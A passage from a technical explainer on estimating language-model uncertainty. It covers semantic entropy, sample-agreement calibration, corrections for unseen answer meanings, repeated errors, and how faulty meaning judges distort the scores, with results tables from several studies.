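If every string were its own class, each share would be 0.1 and the entropy would be ln 10 = 2.30, the highest value ten samples can give, even though most of these answers agree.

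The other version weights each sampled answer s by its likelihood w(s):

P(C) = (sum of w(s) over the sampled answers in C) / (sum of w(s) over all sampled answers)

Farquhar and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities for w(s). These means do not sum to 1, as the previous section showed, so the formula divides by their total. The resulting weights need not match the class probabilities, even with unlimited samples. Using the full string probability for w(s) would not fix this if every repeat of a string is counted. Suppose only two strings are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. In ten draws they appear about 8 and 2 times, and weighting each draw by its string's probability gives the first string a share of 6.4/6.8 = 0.94 instead of 0.8. In practice, the choice between counts and likelihood weights matters little. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in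 *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the two give almost the same distribution on average.

The formula printed in the 2023 paper differs from both versions. It averages −ln P over the classes, giving each class equal weight. For two classes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 1.20, while the entropy is 0.33. The 2024 paper replaced it with the weighted sum.

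### The original experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models without instruction tuning. They sampled ten answers to each of about 8,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 questions from CoQA, which are about a given passage. Although the method's score is about meanings, they judged correctness by wording, counting an answer as correct if it shared enough words in the same order with the reference answer.

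For the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the classes gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the ten answers fell into 3.9 classes on average when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Semantic entropy's advantage over string entropy grew with the number of samples.

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test with six instruction-tuned models (three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon and one of Mistral) and five sets of questions, including biomedical questions and simple arithmetic problems. They asked for full sentences and withheld the source passages, because with the passages the models made too few mistakes to study. Averaged over the 30 combinations, the results were:

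| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| The model's judgement of its own answer, after seeing the sampled alternatives | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

The count-based version did about as well as the likelihood-weighted one, so the method also works for models that do not reveal token probabilities.

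They designed the method to catch what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that another random draw could have produced a different answer. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes give the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Semantic entropy can detect this kind of error, but not one that the model repeats every time. The test questions produced both kinds, so the method's success suggests that many of these models' errors were arbitrary. This may not be true of newer models.

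Longer texts must first be split into individual claims, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they include. From 21 biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy, averaged over the questions for each claim, identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

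### A score for the question or for the answer

Semantic entropy is a score for the question, so in the Australian example it is 0.90 whether the system replies "Canberra" or "Sydney". In the 2024 experiments, the researchers drew the graded answer separately from the ten samples, at a setting that favours the most likely tokens.

Entropy also does not determine how dominant the most common answer is:

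| How ten answers split | Semantic entropy | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.94 | 0.7 |

A rule that accepts every question with entropy below 0.8 would accept the even split and reject the case in which seven out of ten answers agree. If the system returns the most common answer, the share of samples in that answer's class is more relevant than the entropy.

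A model can also have high semantic entropy when all its answers are correct. McCabe and colleagues built a small test set of questions with several correct answers, such as naming a piece of music by Beethoven. If the model names a different symphony each time, its answers differ in meaning but are all correct.

The share of samples in a class estimates the total probability of every way of expressing that answer. Kuhn and colleagues argued that nobody could compute a Brier score for open answers because it would require this total for the correct answer, so they preferred entropy to a probability. Later researchers have used the share to test calibration on open questions.

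### Later comparisons

Newer comparisons are less favourable to semantic entropy. McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven uncertainty scores by how well they separated right from wrong answers on four sets of questions. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5. Both versions of semantic entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. Entropy over strings came third or fourth, ahead of both, which reverses the 2023 and 2024 results.

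Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 methods of detecting errors on 17 datasets. Their averages over eight sets of questions include these AUROC values:

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Entropy over strings, five samples | 0.661 | 0.697 | 0.647 | 0.625 |
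| Token probabilities of a single answer | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |

The score that required the least compute did best on all four models. Among the scores that do not use the model's internal activations, semantic entropy did worst on three of the four.

Differences in design probably explain part of the reversal. Li and colleagues drew five answers instead of ten, and their questions included multiple-choice questions and questions about a supplied passage. A model often gives the same answer to such questions every time. Semantic entropy is then exactly 0, so it cannot rank those questions against one another, whereas token probabilities still differ. Short answers also vary less in wording, so grouping them by meaning has less effect. Still, the two studies show that grouping by meaning does not reliably beat simpler scores. Their main results come from models with at most 14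 billion parameters, so how well the method works on the strongest current models remains unsettled.

### Meanings missing from the sample

A small sample usually makes the model look more certain than it is, because some possible meanings do not turn up and the entropy computed from the observed shares is too low on average. The chance that ten draws miss a meaning with probability 0.1 is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. If there are five meanings with probabilities in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3 : 1/4 : 1/5, ten draws miss one of them on average.

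Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. Their solution uses the species seen only once, since many single sightings suggest that many more species remain unseen. If f₁ classes appear exactly once among n samples, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability covered by the observed classes is

coverage = 1 − f₁/n

In the example, Melbourne is the only class that appears once, so the coverage is 0.9. Dividing the three observed classes by 0.9 gives an estimate of 3.3 classes in total, which McCabe and colleagues call the semantic alphabet size. This estimate relies on unseen classes being about as likely as the observed ones, and it is too low if they are rarer.

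To correct the entropy, the Chao–Shen formula first multiplies each share by the coverage, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. It then divides each term of the entropy by the chance that a class with that probability would appear in the sample at all:

corrected entropy = −Σ q ln q / (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ), where q = coverage × share

This gives 1.06 for the example instead of 0.90. Most of the increase comes from the Melbourne class, because ten samples would often miss a class of that size.

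The Good–Turing estimate fails when all the answers differ, because the estimated coverage is then 0. McCabe and colleagues therefore combined it with a second estimate of the number of classes, computed from how strongly each pair of answers entail each other. They estimated the entropy from ten samples and treated the entropy from 100 samples as the true value. The combined correction had the lowest error for all 20 pairs of model and dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical questions, it cut the mean squared error from 1.68 to 0.80.

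It also ranked right and wrong answers better than plain semantic entropy did, placing fourth or fifth among the eleven scores. But the combined estimate of the number of classes, which involves no entropy calculation, did at least as well.

These corrections take the groups as given. If the entailment test puts equivalent answers into different classes, entropy becomes too high, which may hide the effect of unseen meanings or outweigh it. To check the grouping, McCabe and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer each of 131 questions 100 times, and a person sorted the answers by meaning. The table gives the share of answer pairs on which each method agreed with that person:

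| Method | Answers with several meanings | Answers with one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment judged by GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Entailment judged by a DeBERTa model | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Distance between embeddings, five settings | 0.66–0.82 | 0.60–0.80 |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. All the answers in the last column meant the same thing, so every disagreement there is a false split. The DeBERTa model separated 11% of those pairs, and GPT-4o-mini separated 20%. On another measure of agreement, the best embedding method scored slightly higher than both entailment methods when the answers had several meanings (0.87 against 0.84), so entailment is not clearly better.

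### The share of the largest class

Suppose the system returns the most common answer and reports its class's share of the samples as the confidence. This confidence is too high on average, because a class is more likely to be the largest when the sample happens to contain too much of it. If we chose the class before sampling, its share would be correct on average. With two equally likely classes and ten samples, the larger class has an expected share of 0.62, although its true probability is 0.50.

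Wang and colleagues avoid this by splitting the samples. They use one part to choose the answer and the other to measure its share. The table gives the expected result when there are two classes and ten samples in each part, with ties broken at random:

| True probabilities | Largest share, same samples | Share of the chosen class, new samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
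| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the second row, the held-out estimate is too low for the likelier class, whose probability is 0.60. About 27% of the time, the less likely class is the most common among the first ten samples, and the new samples then estimate that class's probability, which is 0.40. But the held-out share is correct on average for the answer the system actually returns, so it is the better choice for a confidence attached to that answer.

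Wang and colleagues tested both estimators on five commercial models. For the held-out version, they randomly split each question's 50 answers into two halves of 25 and averaged the results over ten such splits. The table gives the expected calibration error on SimpleQA and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. "Stated" is the percentage the model output when prompted for its confidence.

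| Model | SimpleQA, stated | SimpleQA, largest share | SimpleQA, held-out | HLE, stated | HLE, largest share | HLE, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.515 | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.680 | 0.470 | 0.452 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.203 | 0.353 | 0.345 | 0.456 | 0.457 | 0.440 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.377 | 0.181 | 0.172 | 0.792 | 0.536 | 0.523 |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 0.606 | 0.365 | 0.349 | 0.732 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
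| Mistral Large | 0.602 | 0.522 | 0.512 | 0.814 | 0.687 | 0.675 |

A third dataset, PopQA, has questions about little-known subjects and brings the total to 15 pairs of model and dataset. The held-out share had a lower error than the largest share in all 15 pairs, and the lowest error of the three scores in 12. Stated confidence had the lowest error in the other three: Claude on SimpleQA and PopQA, and Mistral on PopQA.

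Holding out samples lowered the error by only 0.006 to 0.020, which is small compared with the error that remained. Most of the miscalibration comes from models repeating wrong answers, which no way of splitting the samples can fix. The held-out share matters more when the two leading answers are close. In those cases, it lowered the error by about 0.05. It would also matter more with ten samples than with 50.

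When a model is overconfident, almost any method that reports lower confidence will look better calibrated, so a lower calibration error does not prove that the held-out share is the better estimate of agreement. Wang and colleagues account for this in their theory. With 50 samples, the held-out version's calibration error is closer to the value that unlimited sampling would give only if the probabilities of the two leading classes differ by less than about 0.09. When the difference is somewhat larger, its error is still lower but further from that value.

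### Temperature, prompt and cost

The shares also depend on the temperature, which controls how random the draws are. The software divides the logarithms of the token probabilities by the temperature and converts the results back into probabilities that sum to 1. If the three cities were single tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 would change these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Semantic entropy would fall from 0.90 to 0.59, although the model itself would be unchanged.

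Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, which balanced the variety of the answers against their accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 but excluded unlikely tokens, and found that such sampling details made little difference to their results. These details may matter little for ranking, but only sampling at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded estimates the class probability.

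The prompt matters even more. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 7B questions from TriviaQA with and without a passage containing the answer. Adding the passage lowered the average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50 and raised accuracy from 26% to 78%. Measuring a system's confidence without the documents it normally retrieves is therefore a poor way to predict how it performs with them.

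Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Kossen and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much as producing a single answer, and even ten samples give only a rough estimate. If 60% of the answers share a meaning, the standard error of that share is 0.15 with ten samples, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 96. The extra computation may be acceptable for a medical question but not for every message in a chat.

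### Probes that avoid sampling

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Kossen and colleagues tested whether hidden states can be used to predict how much the model's answers would vary. They computed semantic entropy from ten sampled answers to each training question and divided the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups. They then trained a probe, a logistic regression, to predict a question's group from a single hidden state. Training requires sampled answers, but nobody has to know which are correct. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer, or none if it uses the hidden state at the end of the question.

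The probe outputs the probability that semantic entropy is high, which is about how much the model's answers vary in meaning and not whether a given answer is right. The probes predicted high semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 on short answers from Llama 2, Mistral and Phi-3 models.

The semantic entropy probes predicted errors about as well as probes trained directly on correctness when the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions. On new datasets they did better, by 2 to 11 points of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100) depending on the model. One explanation Kossen and colleagues offer is that a probe trained on correctness learns which topics in its training data are hard, and this doesn't carry over to other data. The semantic entropy probes still did worse than semantic entropy computed from samples.

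Li and colleagues got a different result when they trained and tested probes on the same datasets. On the question sets in the earlier comparison, the entropy probe had an AUROC of 0.810 for Llama 3.1 8B, while sampled semantic entropy had 0.625. The probe also scored higher on both Qwen3 models and roughly the same on Llama 3.2 3B. It is odd that a prediction of semantic entropy detects errors better than semantic entropy itself. Perhaps the value computed from five samples is noisy, and a probe trained on many questions averages out some of that noise.

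Hidden states may also contain information that the sampled meanings lack. Liang and colleagues give an example from Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, in which all the sampled answers to a maths question agree on a wrong result, but the hidden state resembles the model's hidden states for questions it is uncertain about. Semantic entropy is low in this case, so a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would also miss the error. A probe trained on correctness could in principle detect it. In Li and colleagues' tests, one such probe, SAPLMA, matched or beat the entropy probe on all four models, with AUROCs from 0.740 to 0.810. However, SAPLMA needs labelled answers for training, and the results on new datasets suggest that these should be answers to the kind of question the system will face.

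## When the probability of a meaning matches the rate of being right

Agreement is not the same as accuracy, but for some models the two match closely without recalibration, so meanings with probability 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues measured when this happens and proposed an explanation. Their explanation applies mainly to base models, which are trained only to predict the next token of existing text, not to follow instructions or produce answers that people prefer.

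### Calibration relative to a collapsing function

Take a question x and a collapsing function B. Call the model's most likely class the top class, and let c be its probability. The reference answer y goes through B too, and the top class counts as right if B puts y into it. The model is calibrated relative to B on a set of questions if, for every value p,

share of questions with c = p whose reference answer is in the top class = p

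In this definition, B both groups the outputs and sets the criterion for correctness. If a system groups dates by day but its grader accepts any date in the right year, the confidence and the label refer to different events, so the definition doesn't apply.

The definition also covers only the top class. A model can satisfy it while giving all the other classes the wrong probabilities.

### Miscalibration leaves room to lower the loss

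Training a base model lowers the average of −ln p(y | x), where y is the text that followed x. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that calibration relative to B is equivalent to a statement about this loss.

Consider all the questions on which the top class has probability c, and suppose the top class is right on a share a of them. Multiply the probability of every string in the top class by eᵗ, then divide all probabilities by 1 − c + c·eᵗ so that they sum to 1 again. The log probability of the reference answer rises by t if it is in the top class, and in every case it falls by the log of the divisor. The average loss therefore changes by

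change in loss = ln(1 − c + c·eᵗ) − a·t

At t = 0 the change is 0 and the slope is c − a. The curve is convex, so if c = a, any nonzero t raises the loss. If c and a differ, a small t of the right sign lowers it. The same argument works separately at each level of confidence, so a model is calibrated relative to B exactly when no reweighting of the top class, with t chosen as any function of c, lowers the loss on those questions. This theorem holds for any model, any B and any set of questions.

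For c = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the best factor eᵗ is 0.643. It lowers the top class's probability to 0.6 and reduces the loss by 0.023 nats per question. If a were 0.68, the loss would fall by only 0.001 nats. The reduction shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between c and a, so a model's confidence can be a few percentage points off with almost no increase in training loss.

### From the theorem to real models

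The theorem does not show that any real model is calibrated, because that requires training to have already found these improvements. Nakkiran and colleagues rely on a conjecture that training finds improvements that are easy to learn, and that these ones are easy if the model can predict what kind of answer it is about to give.

The difficulty is that a model writes one token at a time, while the reweighting applies to whole answers. Suppose the question is the capital of Australia, the Canberra class has probability 0.7, and 0.6 would be better. Every possible next token then needs its own adjustment:

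new probability ∝ old probability × (1 + (eᵗ − 1)·g)

Here g is the probability that the answer will end up in the top class if it continues with that token. With eᵗ = 0.643 and invented probabilities for the first token, the adjustment looks like this:

| First token | Old probability | g | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.35 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.30 |
| The | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
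| Sydney | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The factor for "The" depends on how a sentence that starts with it is likely to end. To make the adjustment, a model must be able to estimate, before writing its answer, how likely each beginning is to lead it to answer Canberra, whether or not that answer is correct.

The parts of the argument have different standing:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Calibration relative to B is equivalent to having no useful reweighting of the top class | Proved |
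| The reweighting is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answer class | Proved only that a small circuit can compute it from those predictions |
| Training a base model leaves no easily learned improvement unused | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker claim |
| A base model is calibrated relative to B if it can easily learn to predict its distribution over classes from the question alone | Conjectured and tested |

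The assumption in the third row is plausible because it does not require the best possible model, and because developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point, since they care about the error rate rather than the loss, and some of their models are badly overconfident.

The conjecture also requires the questions to be similar to the training data. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, which collects questions about common misconceptions.

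The theory predicts that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Models trained on preferences or rewards need not be, because the theorem depends on the log loss. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer, may also break calibration, because on a hard problem the model usually can't predict its final answer before working through the steps. The theory doesn't guarantee calibration in these last two cases, but it doesn't rule it out either, so a calibrated reasoning model would not refute it.

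### The evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama. They took factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and maths problems from GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level). Each prompt contained five solved examples and asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or, for maths only, a chain of thought. They sampled the 50 answers per question at temperature 1. A program extracted the final results from most of the maths answers, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model grouped the answers to factual questions.

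Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Their calibration did not depend on their accuracy, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Small models are wrong more often, but their answers also vary more. With 50 samples, the upward bias of the largest share is too small to change this conclusion.

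Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident, and a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B helps explain why. The first was the base model. The second had been through supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers with the same log loss as pretraining. For the third, developers had added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two did better. In the abstract of their ICLR 2026 version, Nakkiran and colleagues blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, which is broader than this comparison supports. *BaseCal* (2026) does cite several studies in which post-training as a whole made models overconfident, and it uses signals from the base model to correct this.

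Chain-of-thought answers to maths problems were poorly calibrated. Base models were underconfident, while instruction-tuned models were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

### How a model can be right and underconfident

A model is underconfident when its most common answer is nearly always right but makes up only a modest share of its answers. Suppose that on each of 100 problems, 60% of a model's chains of thought reach the right answer and the other 40% reach many different wrong ones. The right answer will almost certainly be the most common, so the model's most common answer is right on about 100 problems, with a confidence of only 0.60.

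Whether a confidence of 0.60 is too low depends on which answer the system returns. If it returns the most common result, the confidence should be close to 1. If it runs a single chain and returns that chain's result, it will be right 60% of the time, so 0.60 is correct.

Questions with several right answers cause a similar problem. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) reports that models became more accurate but less confident as the number of right answers grew. The effect was stronger in larger models, such as those with 70 billion parameters, because they alternated among more of the right answers.

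### Testing the mechanism with an adapter

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by measuring how well a model can learn to predict its own answers. They used LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. They tested Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on questions from GSM8K.

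For each question they drew 50 answers from the original model and reduced each to its final result. They then trained the adapter to give these results immediately after the question. For chain-of-thought answers, the adapted model had to skip the reasoning and produce the result that the original model would have reached. The correct answers played no part in the training. On 2,000 new questions, they computed

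gap = (average of −ln of the adapter's probability for the sampled result) − semantic entropy

No predictor can have an average loss below the entropy of the distribution it is predicting, so the gap is zero only if the adapter matches the model's distribution over results.

Five model sizes and three answer styles gave 15 pairs of a gap and a calibration error. Where the gap was small, the original model was well calibrated. The large gaps and large errors came from the chain-of-thought runs and from the smallest model answering in sentences. This fits the theory, but the evidence is a correlation across one model family and one dataset. Chains of thought differ from direct answers in many ways, and some other difference could produce both the large gaps and the large errors. The smallest model's sentence answers are stronger evidence because the prediction held there without any chain of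 thought.

### Later results on reasoning

Some results look at first like counterexamples. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), Müller, Popovič and colleagues tested instruction-tuned and reasoning models, including Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b, on science and maths questions that required long answers. They drew ten answers per prompt and concluded that agreement on the final answer stayed well calibrated, while the models' stated confidence and scores built from token probabilities did not.

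Two features of the study weaken the conflict. First, its main measure is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be a perfect 1 even if accuracy were exactly half the confidence in every bin. Second, on multiple-choice questions the models judged each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect, so the confidence is about whether the verdict on one option is right. A model that unanimously rejected every option would be right three times out of four. The maths tasks, where Müller and colleagues grouped answers by their final number, are closer to the original experiments, and on those tasks the two studies do seem to disagree about how well agreement is calibrated after a chain of thought.

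*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compares answers with and without reasoning in models that can process images. Reasoning improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 pairs of model and dataset that allowed the comparison. For Gemma 3 4B, ECE fell from 0.521 to 0.268 on MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, and from 0.450 to 0.352 on OK-VQA, which asks about photographs. These errors are still large, and the Gemma model is instruction-tuned and was poorly calibrated without reasoning. Reasoning could still worsen the calibration of a base model that was calibrated to begin with.

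Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples from GPT-4.1 models. Fifty-three people had drawn these samples using their own prompts, with 50 samples per question. The table shows results for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The last row comes from a smaller check in which the model reasoned internally, with ten samples for each of 48 of the questions.

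| Model | Average agreement | Accuracy of the most common answer | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.35 |

Chain of thought helped GPT-4.1 mini mostly by making it more accurate, since agreement between its answers hardly changed. The larger GPT-4.1 gave more consistent answers than the mini model but was no more accurate. Its most common answer had a share of at least 0.8 on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 was also more consistent but less accurate than the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right on 63% of the questions and had an ECE of 0.24. Newer models have replaced all of these, and some GPQA questions may have wrong reference answers. Still, these results show that class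 probabilities do not become trustworthy simply because a model is stronger or reasons before it answers.

The temperature matters too, because the theory applies only to sampling at temperature 1. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that, in a test on forecasting questions, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 cut agreement from 66% to 30%. Accuracy stayed near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6. Changing the temperature can therefore change whether a model looks overconfident while barely affecting how often it is right. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, criticise setting the temperature by rule of thumb and recalibrate it instead.

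### Calibration for one event may not carry over to another

Even a well-calibrated class probability can become miscalibrated when the classes change. Suppose a model answers many questions about when satellites were launched, and each time gives probability 0.5 to one day in 1998, 0.3 to a day in 1999 and 0.2 to another day in 1998. Suppose the first date is right half the time, the second is right the other half, and the third is never right:

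| Class | Predicted | True frequency |
|---|---|---|
| First day in 1998 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Day in 1999 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Other day in 1998 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Either day in 1998 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The top class is calibrated. If the user only needs the year, we merge the first and third classes. The merged class has a predicted probability of 0.7 but is right only half the time. The model's probabilities for the lower classes were already wrong, and merging brought that error into the top class.

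This cannot happen if the whole distribution is calibrated. That stronger property means that among all questions given the same list of probabilities q₁, q₂, q₃, …, the first class is right on a share q₁ of them, the second on a share q₂, and so on. Under a merging rule chosen in advance, each merged class S has predicted probability r, the sum of qₖ over the original classes k in S.

1. Take the questions with one particular list q. Exactly one original class is right on each question, so we can add the shares: S is right on a share equal to the sum of qₖ over k in S, which is r.
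2. Different lists can lead to the same merged probabilities. The questions with these merged probabilities are then a mixture of groups, and by step 1, S is right on a share r of every group. It is therefore right on a share r of the mixture.

The same holds for every merged class, so the whole merged distribution is calibrated, and so is its top class. The merging rule has to treat all questions with the same list alike. If someone chose which classes to merge after seeing the correct answers, step 1 would fail.

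Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect language models to have this stronger property. With many possible classes, there are too many lists of probabilities to check it, let alone for training to correct every error. Their conjecture applies separately to each collapsing function, so a base model that can predict its own distribution over days, and therefore over years, should be calibrated for both. This prediction still needs to be tested for each grouping, because a good result for days doesn't prove anything about years.

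Ding changed the order of the options in 48 multiple-choice questions from GPQA. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29, and that of GPT-4.1 from 0.46 to 0.39, although with so few questions the drops are uncertain. The most common answer kept the same content across the different orders on only 35% of the questions for the mini model and 56% for GPT-4.1. So if fifty samples all choose "C", the model gives that letter a high probability with the options in that order, but it might not choose the same content under another letter.

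### Errors that every sample repeats

If a model repeats the same error every time, a class probability can't reveal it, and drawing more samples only estimates that probability more precisely. Calibration limits how common such errors are but doesn't show which answers they affect.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these cases on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. They counted a model's most likely answer as a self-consistent error if it was wrong and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as it. The probability of that meaning can be below 1, since a meaning with probability 0.9 fills all 15 samples about a fifth of the time. Across Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion, the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly with size, while other errors became much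 rarer.

They then tested how well different scores separate right answers from each kind of error. The table gives the range of AUROC over the two datasets and four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12B Mistral model.

| Score | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| The model's check of its own answer | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
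| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition, because these errors have entropy at or near zero. The other rows are more informative. Token probabilities were little better than guessing, but probes, which must be trained on labelled answers, did much better.

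Reasoning seems to make errors rarer and more repetitive. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested Qwen3 8B and 32B, each with its reasoning mode on and off, so the weights were the same in both modes. For each problem with at least two wrong answers among eight samples, Althoubi computed the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match. If four of five wrong answers are "12" and the other is "15", this chance is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6.

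The chance was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five datasets. For the 32B model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong, so Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems where the model gave at least two wrong answers both with and without reasoning. The chance was again higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems.

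At the same time, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A reasoning model can therefore make fewer mistakes, while those that remain are harder to detect from disagreement among its samples. Token probabilities may not help detect these mistakes. For the 8B model, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be correct when reasoning was off but less likely when it was on.

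A second model can catch repeated errors only if it doesn't make the same ones. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had a self-consistent error. Ding's results are less encouraging. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 GPQA questions, and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Chance would have produced about five matches (38%), given how often each model's errors fell on each answer letter.

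The two results measure different things. Tan and colleagues counted all of Qwen's repeated errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly, while Ding looked only at questions that both models got wrong. A question with four options also has far fewer possible wrong answers than an open question. A second model from another company is therefore a useful check, but when it agrees with the first, both may be making the same mistake.

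## Where judgements of same meaning go wrong

A class probability can be wrong because the answering model repeats an error, or because the program that later sorts the answers into classes makes a mistake. We call this program the judge. It may be an entailment model, a comparison of embeddings or a second language model with a prompt. The judge can make a false split, which separates equivalent answers, or a false merge, which groups answers that differ in a way that matters.

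### What each error does to the numbers

In the earlier example of ten answers about the capital of Australia, six name Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. The system returns the most common answer and reports its share of the ten as its confidence.

| Grouping | Shares | Answer returned | Confidence | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Canberra | 0.6 | 0.90 |
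| False split: Canberra 4 + 2 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | Canberra | 0.4 | 1.28 |
| False split: Canberra 2 + 2 + 2 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | Sydney | 0.3 | 1.56 |
| False merge: Sydney with Melbourne | 0.6, 0.4 | Canberra | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| False merge: Canberra with Sydney | 0.9, 0.1 | Canberra or Sydney | 0.9 | 0.33 |

Splits raise the entropy and merges lower it. If a class with probability P breaks into two parts that hold fractions r and 1 − r of it, then

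increase in entropy = P × (−r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r))

For the first split this is 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.38. A merge lowers the entropy by the same formula, so errors in large classes distort it most. The second split also changes the answer, because it makes Sydney the largest class. In the last row, the confidence of 0.9 belongs to a class that contains two different cities, so whether the output is right depends on which string the system picks from that class.

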